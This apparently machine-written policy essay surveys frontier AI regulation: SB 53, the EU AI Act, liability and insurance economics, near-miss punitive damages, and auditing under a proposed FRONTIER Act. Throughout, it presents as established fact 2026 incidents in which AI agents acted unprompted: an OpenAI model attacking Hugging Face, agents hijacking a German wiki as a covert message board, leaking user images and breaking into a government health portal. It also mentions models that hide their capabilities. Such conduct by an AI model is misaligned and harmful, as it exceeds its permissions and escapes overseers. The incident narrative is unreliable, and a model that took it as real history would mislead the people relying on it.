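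In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes these questions and an open letter to the European Council from campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament. The signatories urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement of the Act, up to fines and removal from the market, and to build the EU's own capacity to check companies' claims. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) had noted critics' complaints about the pace and staffing of enforcement. The Commission learned more about the Hugging Face attack through official channels than California did, but officially requesting information is a much weaker step than stopping a model.

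### Keeping the rules current

Both systems leave room for revision. One approach, recommended in *From Principles to Rules* (Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), is to start with principles and make them more specific as knowledge improves. At first, the law would require something broad, such as safe development. As testing methods mature, regulators would replace parts of that duty with rules, such as requiring developers to run a particular test in a particular way.

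In the early stage, a company cannot be sure what will satisfy a principle, and a regulator that wants to punish a breach has to argue about what the principle meant. Schuett and his co-authors therefore attach two conditions to their proposal: officials should closely supervise how developers interpret the principles, and governments should urgently build the expertise to do so. SB 53 imposes broad duties but provides for very little of this supervision. The EU comes closer to the proposal, because the AI Office receives each signatory's reports and can question them.

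Legislators also have to choose a trigger that will still make sense in a few years, and compute thresholds age quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. If a model with that ability takes C operations to train today, a developer will need only

C(t) = C / 3ᵗ

after t years. An ability that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations in January 2026 would then take 10²⁶ a year later and about 3.3 × 10²⁵ by January 2028. SB 53 would have covered the first model comfortably and would miss the last one, although the two are equally dangerous. If developers also spend more computation on ordinary products, the same threshold will begin to cover models that worry nobody. In exchange for these errors, a compute threshold offers certainty, since a developer can usually work out before training whether the law will apply.

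To deal with this, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's main definitions. The department cannot change them itself. As Moses explains, a California bill ordinarily takes effect in the January after it passes, so a threshold that the department calls outdated at the start of 2027 would normally stay in force until 2028. On the illustrative figures, the necessary computation would fall by another two-thirds in the meantime.

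An agency that can write binding rules can act faster than a legislature. LawAI proposes letting California's Office of Emergency Services add new kinds of reportable incident by regulation. Companies would lose some certainty, because officials could extend companies' duties without a legislative vote, but an agency could enforce the new rule in court. Guidance is even quicker to issue but much weaker. The European Commission's guidelines on cyberattacks filled an obvious gap in the AI Act, but a developer can still argue that the Act itself doesn't require it to report cyberattacks.

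Another approach is to regulate the company instead of the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan favour this in their 2025 paper on entity-based regulation, and suggest that spending on AI research and development could trigger the duties. (Ball, who also advised Singer and colleagues, now works at OpenAI.) Regulators can infer less about any one model from a company's spending, but a spending trigger does not become obsolete when someone finds a cheaper training method. The duties can also cover everything that happens inside the laboratory, including experiments on models the company never means to sell, which is a considerable advantage given the 2026 incidents.

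A laboratory with rich investors but few customers could train the world's most capable model and still fall below SB 53's revenue threshold, which would exempt it from most of the law's duties. Anthropic's proposal partly closes this gap by also covering companies that spend enough on research. A small company that copies or cheaply reproduces a dangerous model would still fall below both thresholds. California's legislators acknowledged in the text of SB 53 that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need another law.

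A federal statute could make much of this state regulation irrelevant. In June two members of Congress, one from each party, published a draft that would drop the requirement for actual harm from the definition of a critical safety incident. According to FPF, it would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate model development. California could not then correct its own rules if the federal ones proved inadequate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a growing consensus on making developers publish safety frameworks, so the content of a federal law may be easier to settle than who can revise it.

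### Does compulsory planning work?

Scholars call this kind of law management-based regulation. It requires a company to study its own risks, write a plan and, in some versions, carry the plan out. The government does not dictate which technology the company uses or what result it must achieve. The approach suits industries where firms differ widely and officials cannot easily measure the outcome, and at least the second condition holds for frontier AI.

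The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989, a well-known example, requires factories that handle large amounts of listed chemicals to write a plan for how they could use less. A state-licensed planner must certify the plan, but the law does not require factories to carry it out, so one could comply fully and pollute as much as before.

Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) tested whether laws like this one had any effect. She used data on about 31,000 plants to compare those in Massachusetts and 13 other states with such laws to those elsewhere. Toxic releases fell by about 30% more where planning was compulsory, and plants there were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source. The effect faded after about six years. One plausible explanation is that managers found the cheap improvements first and then had little reason to look for expensive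 ones.

This is encouraging, especially compared with the chemical industry's voluntary programme, whose members improved more slowly than other firms. A legal duty to plan seems to have made companies look for savings they had overlooked. But two differences make it a weaker precedent for AI. Using fewer chemicals often saves a factory money, whereas a developer that delays a model to improve its safeguards may lose its lead. Bennear and those who studied the voluntary programme could also measure success from factories' compulsory emissions reports. Nobody has a yearly figure for the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened, so a state could not easily tell whether the plans were working or when their effect had begun to fade.

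In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum argue for applying the method to AI on the grounds that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed barriers. A duty to manage risk would let developers try new methods under supervision, much as a leash lets a dog explore while its owner keeps control. They stress that a leash protects people only if someone keeps a firm grip on it. SB 53 falls short here because California has given its officials few means of knowing what a developer is doing. Their argument therefore supports the EU's version of the approach more than California's, if the AI Office acquires enough staff to use its powers.

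### When a weak rule makes AI less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, 2025) shows that some weak laws can do harm, so passing a weak law now and strengthening it later can be risky. In the paper's model, one company develops a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use. Both can invest in safety, and they share the revenue from the finished product.

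A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this happens. A developer supplies a model to a company that makes hospital software. Each point of safety in the finished product brings in $1 million, which the two companies split equally. Adding x points costs the company that adds them x²/16 million dollars. With no rule, each company adds four points, because a fifth would cost it more than its half of the added revenue.

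| Rule | Points added by the developer | Points added by the software company | Total safety | Developer's profit | Software company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 8 | $3 million | $3 million |
| The finished product must score at least 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | $3.5 million | $0.4 million |
| Each company must add at least 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | $4 million | $4 million |

The second rule sets a minimum of 7 for the software company alone. This is below the level of safety the two companies had already reached, but the rule still makes the product less safe. The developer knows that the software company must reach 7 regardless, so it stops investing in safety and keeps its share of the revenue. Any minimum between 6 and 8 has this effect. The third rule leaves both companies better off than no rule, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

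Laufer and his co-authors find both results in their fuller model, which also includes product performance and how the companies bargain over revenue. The harmful result arises when a weak standard applies only to the companies that adapt an AI model, so it is not direct evidence against SB 53, which places duties on the developer. It is stronger evidence against proposals to regulate only the uses of AI and leave general-purpose models alone, an idea that often appeals to people who want light regulation.

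The more favourable result depends on a measurable standard and penalties strict enough to make both companies meet it. SB 53 sets no safety standard, and a $1 million penalty is small compared with a leading developer's revenue. The EU's fines are large enough to matter, but the Commission would still have to prove that a developer had failed to reduce a risk that nobody can yet measure well.

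## Liability and insurance

California can fine a developer at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53, but damages have no such limit. If a model causes $10 billion of harm and the victims win in court, the developer owes them $10 billion.

Economists treat the prospect of liability as a substitute for official judgement. Suppose a $20 million monitoring system would prevent an expected $50 million of harm. A developer that would have to pay for that harm would buy the system to save money, and no official would need to know the system exists. If the system would prevent only $5 million of harm, the developer would sensibly leave it out. The company that knows the model best chooses the precautions and pays if they fail. Liability also applies from the first day of training, so it covers laboratory accidents that happen before any approval at release.

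This depends on the developer expecting to pay for all the harm it causes, but for several reasons it may not.

### What a claimant must prove

| Basis of the claim | What the injured person must prove |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm |
| Product defect | The model was defective, and the defect caused the harm |
| Strict liability | The model caused the harm |

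Negligence is the usual rule in American accident law. Using it instead of licensing removes less official judgement than it seems to, because a court still has to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. A licensing official would face much the same question before any harm occurred.

Claimants may struggle to show what reasonable care requires. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because OpenAI had presented evidence of its efforts to reduce errors, while Walters had not shown what a careful company would have done differently. That was a defamation case about one false answer, but someone suing a developer over a cyberattack could have the same difficulty, since developers' precautions vary and few laws set a minimum.

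Under strict liability, a company pays for the damage it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. This rule applies to blasting rock with dynamite, for example, because the law treats blasting as "abnormally dangerous". In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for treating frontier AI development in much the same way. The developer would then also pay for accidents that no worthwhile precaution could have prevented, which would give it a reason to consider whether to build the model at all.

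A product claim falls between these two, because the claimant must show that the product was defective but not that its maker was careless. Under the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill (text at congress.wiki), a claimant alleging a defective design would usually have to prove that the developer could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative. For a frontier model, that might mean showing that different training or a stricter classifier would have prevented the harm. Few victims could show this without access to the developer's systems.

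In July the Future of Life Institute (2026) published model state bills for both strict liability and product liability. Under the strict liability bill, victims of catastrophic harm would receive compensation "without proving negligence, defect, or absence of human control". A developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or modified version. This would put a heavy burden on developers of open models, because they cannot monitor or withdraw the copies. Under the product liability bill, courts would instead decide whether a model is defective by considering factors that include its human controls and how rigorously the developer tested it.

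### Shavell's four tests

Steven Shavell set out the standard way to choose between liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He identified four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works best when companies understand their risks better than officials do. AI developers usually know more about their own models, which is a strong argument for letting them choose the precautions against ordinary faults. That argument is weaker for catastrophic risks. OpenAI underestimated the model that attacked Hugging Face, and the threat of damages cannot make a company guard against a danger it has not noticed. Government scientists may also know more about biological weapons than a software company does, partly because they have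 access to secret intelligence.

Ability to pay favours regulation whenever the possible harm is larger than the company's assets, as it is for the worst risks from AI.

Developers might also escape liability because causation could be very hard to prove, which favours regulation. In the Massachusetts laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made beginners about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a task, though the true figure could be quite different. If that estimate applied to attackers, 10 of every 14 successful attacks by people using AI would have succeeded without it, so the chance that the model made the difference in any one attack would be 4 in 14, or about 29%. American courts generally require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. With no other evidence, the developer would pay for none of the 14 attacks, even though four would have failed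 without its model. Making the developer pay 29% of the damage from each attack would get the total right, but courts seldom divide damages in this way.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that rules written for makers of conventional military equipment can shield AI companies from liability when their models fail, even if the companies should have anticipated the risk.

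Liability costs less to run than pre-approval, because courts act only after someone suffers harm, while a regulator has to review harmless models too. In the earlier illustration, a 30-day review cost society $1.5 billion in delay for every model. Lawsuits are also expensive, and in a later survey of accident law Shavell counts lawyers' fees, litigants' time and the running of the courts among their costs. But a company that causes no accidents avoids most of these costs.

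If a faulty AI product loses a customer's files, all four tests favour liability or nearly do. But if someone starts an epidemic with a model's help, the developer would be unable to pay for the harm and difficult to sue, which are strong reasons not to rely on liability alone.

### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

A simple model shows how much protection is lost when a developer is judgment-proof. Let x be what the company spends on care, p the chance of an accident if it spends nothing, and L what it would have to pay after an accident. Let k measure how quickly spending reduces the risk. The company minimises

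x + p·e^(−kx)·L

and the best amount to spend is

x = ln(p·k·L) / k

Suppose p is 1% and k is 1 per $100 million, so each $100 million spent on care removes about 63% of the remaining risk. An accident would do $1 trillion of harm, but the company has only $50 billion.

| What the company stands to lose | Spending on care | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| The full $1 trillion | $461 million | 0.01% |
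| Its $50 billion of assets | $161 million | 0.2% |

The company spends $300 million too little on precautions, and the remaining risk is 20 times as high as it should be. In this model, that multiple always equals the ratio of the harm to the company's assets, however effective the precautions are. By saving $300 million, the company adds $1.9 billion to society's expected harm.

A negligence rule would not solve this. If the company spent the full $461 million, it would have taken reasonable care and would owe nothing after an accident. If it spent only $161 million, it would face a 0.2% chance of losing $50 billion, an expected loss of $100 million. Its total expected cost would be $261 million, so carelessness would still be cheaper.

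The model leaves out some things that would make a real company more careful, such as its executives' consciences and fear of prison. On the other hand, much of a developer's wealth is the market value of its shares, which would probably collapse after a catastrophe, when victims needed the money.

Regulation can correct much of this error even if officials know little. Requiring every developer to spend at least $300 million on effective precautions would cut the remaining risk from 0.2% to 0.05%. To set that requirement, an official would need to know only that $161 million was too little, not that $461 million was ideal.

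Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found more generally that using regulation and liability together is usually better than using either alone. Regulators set imperfect rules because they don't know each company's risks, while liability fails when companies cannot pay or may not be sued. Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson added another reason in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990). When companies cannot predict what a court will count as reasonable care, some take too little and others too much. A safety rule can raise care where it is too low, but if liability also applies, the rule should demand less than it would alone, because the threat of damages leads companies to take some care beyond what the rule requires.

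Some proposals offer safe harbours, which would protect companies from lawsuits if they meet the official minimum. A company with such protection has no financial reason to do more, so a rule that officials deliberately set low becomes the most that anyone does. Anthropic proposes that compliance with federal rules should not by itself give developers immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability under state law. That is the right position if the rules are only a minimum. Immunity could still be worth offering if developers gave up something valuable in return. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, considers liability, immunity in exchange for disclosure, and quick relief for victims, and concludes that the main task is to combine the three.

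### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should do much more, because it directly addresses the central problem that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them.

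Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims. He accepts that ordinary damages cannot cover such harms, and if everyone is dead, nobody can sue. He therefore proposes charging for the danger before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) in cases where a model does limited harm but could easily have done far more.

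The company in the example could pay only $50 billion of a $1 trillion loss, leaving $950 billion unpaid. If there are 100 near misses for every catastrophe, and the same precautions prevent both, a court could add $9.5 billion to the damages for each near miss. The company would then face the full cost of the risk on average and would spend the right amount on care. But if there were only ten near misses per catastrophe, the extra charge would have to be $95 billion, more than the company could pay. With these figures, near misses must be at least 19 times as common as catastrophes for the scheme to work fully.

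There are now many candidates for such cases. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists several incidents besides the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI admitted that its agents had hijacked a German wiki to use as a covert message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and broken into an Australian government health insurance portal. Ordinary damages would probably be small, since they would cover little more than investigation and repairs. Under Weil's proposal, a court would also consider how much worse the same failure could have been.

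A court would find it very hard to set the extra charge, because a judge or jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and informed people's estimates differ by a factor of 100. Liability is supposed to avoid the need for an official to make such estimates, but here the judge or jury would have to make them, with less technical help than a specialised agency would have.

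Current American law would also be an obstacle, because it usually reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation would rarely be constitutional. If a near miss did $100 million of damage, an extra $9.5 billion in punitive damages would be 95 times the compensation. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his proposal, describes his account of existing law as largely uncontroversial and his remedies as much more contested.

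A developer might also prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. For example, it could stop its agents from entering other companies' systems without permission, which is embarrassing and easy to detect, while doing little about a model that deliberately hides its capabilities. Weil accepts that liability could give companies strong incentives to remove such warning signs. He would allow the extra damages only where the cheapest way to prevent the smaller harm would also tend to reduce the larger risk. This limit is sensible, but a court would need to understand the technology well to apply it.

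### Compulsory insurance and what insurers will cover

Weil also proposes compulsory insurance. In a February 2026 talk, described in Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, he proposed combining it with strict liability and requiring more cover as a model's potentially dangerous capabilities grow. Punitive damages would address uninsurable risks.

Suppose the company in the example has to buy $200 billion of cover. If the insurer can see how careful the company is and sets the premium accordingly, the company in effect has $250 billion at stake, including its own assets. It spends $322 million on care, and the remaining risk falls from 0.2% to 0.04%. But if the insurer charges a flat premium because it cannot judge the company's precautions, the company spends $161 million as before, so the accident is just as likely as it was without insurance, although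 victims would receive more money.

The insurer therefore needs to assess the model, and has all the same difficulties with safety tests as an official would. If the law forbids a developer to release a model without insurance, and no insurer will sell it a policy, the developer has to wait, so compulsory insurance is a private form of pre-approval. Insurers stand to lose their own money if they approve a dangerous model, which is a better incentive than most officials have. But they gain little from the public benefits of a safe model, so they may be too cautious.

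So far, insurers have mostly tried to limit their exposure to AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. In January 2026, Verisk, a company whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. But some insurers do offer specialist cover. In 2025 a start-up called Armilla launched policies through insurers at Lloyd's of London that cover businesses against legal claims when an AI tool, such as a customer service chatbot, performs worse than expected.

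Such policies cover frequent, modest losses, so insurers soon have enough claims data to set a price. They have no such data for catastrophes, and a single flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. The Financial Times also reported in 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources thought the real figure was much lower. Cover of $300 million would pay for 0.03% of a $1 trillion loss.

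The American nuclear industry has dealt with a similar problem since 1957 under the Price-Anderson Act. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance, and after a larger accident every operator in the country contributes to a common pool. Together these provide about $16 billion, which is also the legal cap on the industry's liability. A pool for AI would give each developer a good reason to watch the others' precautions. But the nuclear pool draws on dozens of reactors, and there are only a handful of leading AI developers. Four companies with $50 billion each would have to give up everything they own to cover a fifth of a $1 trillion loss.

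### The lawsuits so far

Nearly all the AI injury suits up to December 2026 concern chatbots and their users, especially children. The best known is *Garcia v. Character.AI*, which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let her product liability claim go ahead. The judge accepted that the chatbot app could be a product, and *UIC Law Library's AI as a Product* notes that the claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, on undisclosed terms. A settlement sets no precedent, so the May 2025 ruling remains only an early decision by one trial court.

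The parents of another teenager, who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. *JD Supra's Emerging Legal Challenges* lists their claims, which include defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. Pleading both is a normal precaution when it is unclear which rule a court will apply to a chatbot.

More cases followed on 14 October 2026, when the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that many of the accusations resembled claims that Meta had settled in August over teenagers' use of social media. They also counted five new private complaints that week. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, filed three of them, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

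These lawsuits may already have changed how companies behave. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the parents sued in August 2025, and Character.AI stopped minors from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. The lawsuits were not the only pressure, since regulators and the press were also pressing both companies. But both companies acted before any jury had awarded damages, as they would if the threat of liability deterred them. Older industries such as medical devices provide a longer record of how companies respond to liability.

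The same cases show that courts are slow. Almost two years passed between the death in *Garcia* and the settlement, and frontier developers released several generations of models in that time. The plaintiffs could also identify the victim and the product, and they had a written record of the conversations. Victims of a catastrophe might lack these advantages.

### New liability laws

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier to bring claims for harm caused by AI. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely.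 The directive also stops countries from capping a producer's total liability, which the old law allowed.

These rules would considerably help a family suing over a chatbot, but they would help less after a large cyberattack. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, such as death, injury, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data. Property used only for work is excluded, as is any data used for work. As a company, Hugging Face could not have used the directive to recover its costs. Unless a country decides otherwise, a company can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could excuse frontier AI developers in the cases that are hardest to foresee.

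A proposed companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over careless conduct, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. After the recent incidents with AI agents, politicians have called for a replacement. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one AI product.

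California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, stops developers from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but claimants still have to prove the rest of their case (*MultiState's California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*).

Congress has several liability proposals before it but has passed none. A September draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senators of both parties have called for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models, according to Law360. In October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm by AI agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

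The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this an ambitious regime. In November, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's three sponsors, announced an outline with civil penalties for violations, which punish the developer but do not compensate anyone it has harmed.

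That description fits the Hugging Face attack closely, because nobody had told OpenAI's models to break into another company's systems. It would matter little that the main model was unreleased or that Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI covering the damage. A biological attack fits less well, because a person would carry it out and the developer could argue that its model had only answered questions.

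## Outside auditors and licensed verifiers

Courts award damages only after someone has been harmed, and an insurer that wants to price the risk beforehand has to examine the model. A government can require such an examination directly by making developers hire an outside auditor. The developer still decides whether its model is safe enough, but the auditor has seen the evidence and put an opinion on record.

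### Two jobs for an outsider

An outsider can check whether a company follows its own safety framework, or judge whether the framework is good enough. People use the word "audit" for both, but a company can pass one and fail the other.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to run biology tests every six months and to add safeguards to any model that scores above 80%. A compliance auditor checks the dates, scores and safeguards against those promises, so a company that promises very little can pass every year. Someone judging adequacy asks whether 80% is a sensible threshold and whether the tests would reveal the danger. That takes experts in biology and AI, and they may well disagree.

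A compliance auditor would have caught the tests that Anthropic finished three days late in the first year of its safety policy. The same auditor would probably not have objected in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause, because the company is free to change its own policy. Only an auditor who assessed the policy itself, rather than compliance with it, could have asked whether the new version was safe enough.

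The most detailed plan for both jobs is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July. They had published a discussion draft seven weeks earlier, a pace that *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as fast for Congress on any subject. Trahan has since revised the bill, but the details below come from the July text.

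| Tier | Which developers | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | None required |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Annual audit of compliance |
| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over three years | Annual audit, plus continuing assessment of adequacy by an IVO |

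The bill would require every frontier developer to publish a report on each new model and to tell the Commerce Department about any critical safety incident within 72 hours. Loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so the bill avoids the main gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed in California's law.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. If more efficient training methods let developers train dangerous models with less compute than the threshold, officials would have to ask Congress for a new law to cover those models.

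### From licence to emergency order

The annual compliance auditor needs relevant expertise but no government licence, while an IVO, the private body that judges adequacy, must be licensed. To apply, it would submit a plan covering its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up as models change. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.

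A very large developer would then choose an IVO and give it access to unredacted records, staff and computer systems. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, but the IVO would have to describe in its report anything it was not allowed to see. The IVO's work would cover models the developer uses only internally, which matters because most of the incidents of 2026 happened inside laboratories or during testing.

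The IVO would report at least every six months, to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw the findings. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will correct any weakness. The IVO would then have seven days to say whether that plan is enough. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to say so within seven days of reaching that conclusion.

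The bill defines protection as adequate if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This is close to the earlier formula, so two honest IVOs that estimate the risk differently could reach opposite conclusions about the same safeguards.

An unfavourable report would not by itself stop a release. A developer that refused access or failed to respond could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but the bill contains no clear duty to carry out the IVO's recommendations. Publicity might persuade a company that cares about its reputation to follow them.

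The bill provides stronger powers against a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that finds such a risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. This period begins when the IVO reaches its decision, so an IVO could deliberate for a month and still meet the deadline.

With or without a referral, the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and the Secretary could issue one without warning if the danger left no time for a hearing. The developer could then apply for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a fresh finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

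This is a power to block, because a developer could release its model without waiting for approval from the IVO or the Secretary. The bill leaves a wide gap between an inadequate safeguard and an imminent catastrophe. For example, an IVO might find that a company's biology safeguards are plainly too weak without knowing of anyone about to exploit them. Whether that counts as an imminent catastrophe would depend on how the Secretary reads "imminent".

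The system would also take time to start. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. If officials used all 180 days, the first assessments might begin 18 months or more after the bill became law.

### The states and the revised bill

The July text would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The June draft would have overridden a broader set of state laws, but only for three years, while the July text has no expiry date.

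Illinois had the most to lose from the federal bill. Its SB 315, signed that same month, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted. The federal bill would have replaced those audits with its own, so developers would still have been audited. But if the federal audits had proved weak, Illinois could not have required better ones.

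Supporters of auditing disagreed about the trade. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far and praised its narrower override and its auditing provisions. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the override and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations. Without such a route, audits could be seriously weakened. The bill lets members of the public report safety incidents in confidence, but an employee who saw managers hide records from an auditor would not be reporting a safety incident.

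Trahan published a summary of her revised bill on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service, with the full text to follow. By early December, Hashim and colleagues had reported that the new version would no longer override stronger state laws. It still would not set binding federal safety standards. Congress has passed neither version. If the revised bill passed in that form, Illinois could keep its audits and other states could require stricter ones, though developers might have to satisfy several auditors with different instructions.

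### The voluntary version

Six companies have already promised to hire auditors without being legally required to. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. It calls for internal controls, independent audits and a board committee to review progress. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start.

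The commitment had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met a White House task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed, with SpaceX now named in place of xAI:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
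- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

A company that misses these dates faces no penalty, and the auditors have no deadline. Four weeks is a short time to choose an auditor, agree on access and define the work, so some companies may just hire a firm they already know. And if the auditor is meant to check compliance with standards that the company will write a month later, the first report may contain very little.

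Still, voluntary audits could produce something useful sooner than any statute. The FRONTIER Act would give developers a year after enactment just to hire their first compliance auditor, and Illinois's audits are more than a year away. A voluntary audit published in spring 2027 would at least show Congress what auditors can learn and what companies refuse to disclose.

Effective outside auditing will depend heavily on records. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. An example emerged in late September. Duball describes a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff's security concerns months before the Hugging Face attack, while executives pressed for faster testing. An auditor would have learned more from those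 emails than from any policy document, but only if able to request them.

### The case for a market in verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, make the main argument for using private regulators in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments struggle to keep up with the technology or match the industry's salaries when hiring experts, while companies that regulate themselves answer to nobody outside. They propose that government should decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one.

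For self-driving cars, for example, the government might set a maximum number of serious accidents per million miles. One private regulator might rely on simulations and another on sensors in every car, and manufacturers would choose whichever regulator kept them under the limit most cheaply. The government would need to understand accident statistics but not the software. It would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients had too many crashes.

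Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a market for it. Such a market is attractive when nobody knows the best way to test a model, because several firms can try different methods at once, while a single agency would have to choose one.

But the car example works because crashes are frequent enough to count. Nobody can compare verifiers by the number of catastrophes their clients cause, since even a poor verifier's clients would probably cause none for years. The government would have to judge the verifiers' methods instead, which requires much of the expertise the market was supposed to supply.

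### Who chooses and who pays

The usual objection is that a firm chosen and paid by the company it assesses will be lenient, because a harsh report may cost it the contract. Let F be what the contract is worth to the verifier, r the extra chance of losing it after a harsh report, V the value of the verifier's licence and c the chance that officials discover its leniency and revoke the licence. Leniency pays when

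r·F > c·V

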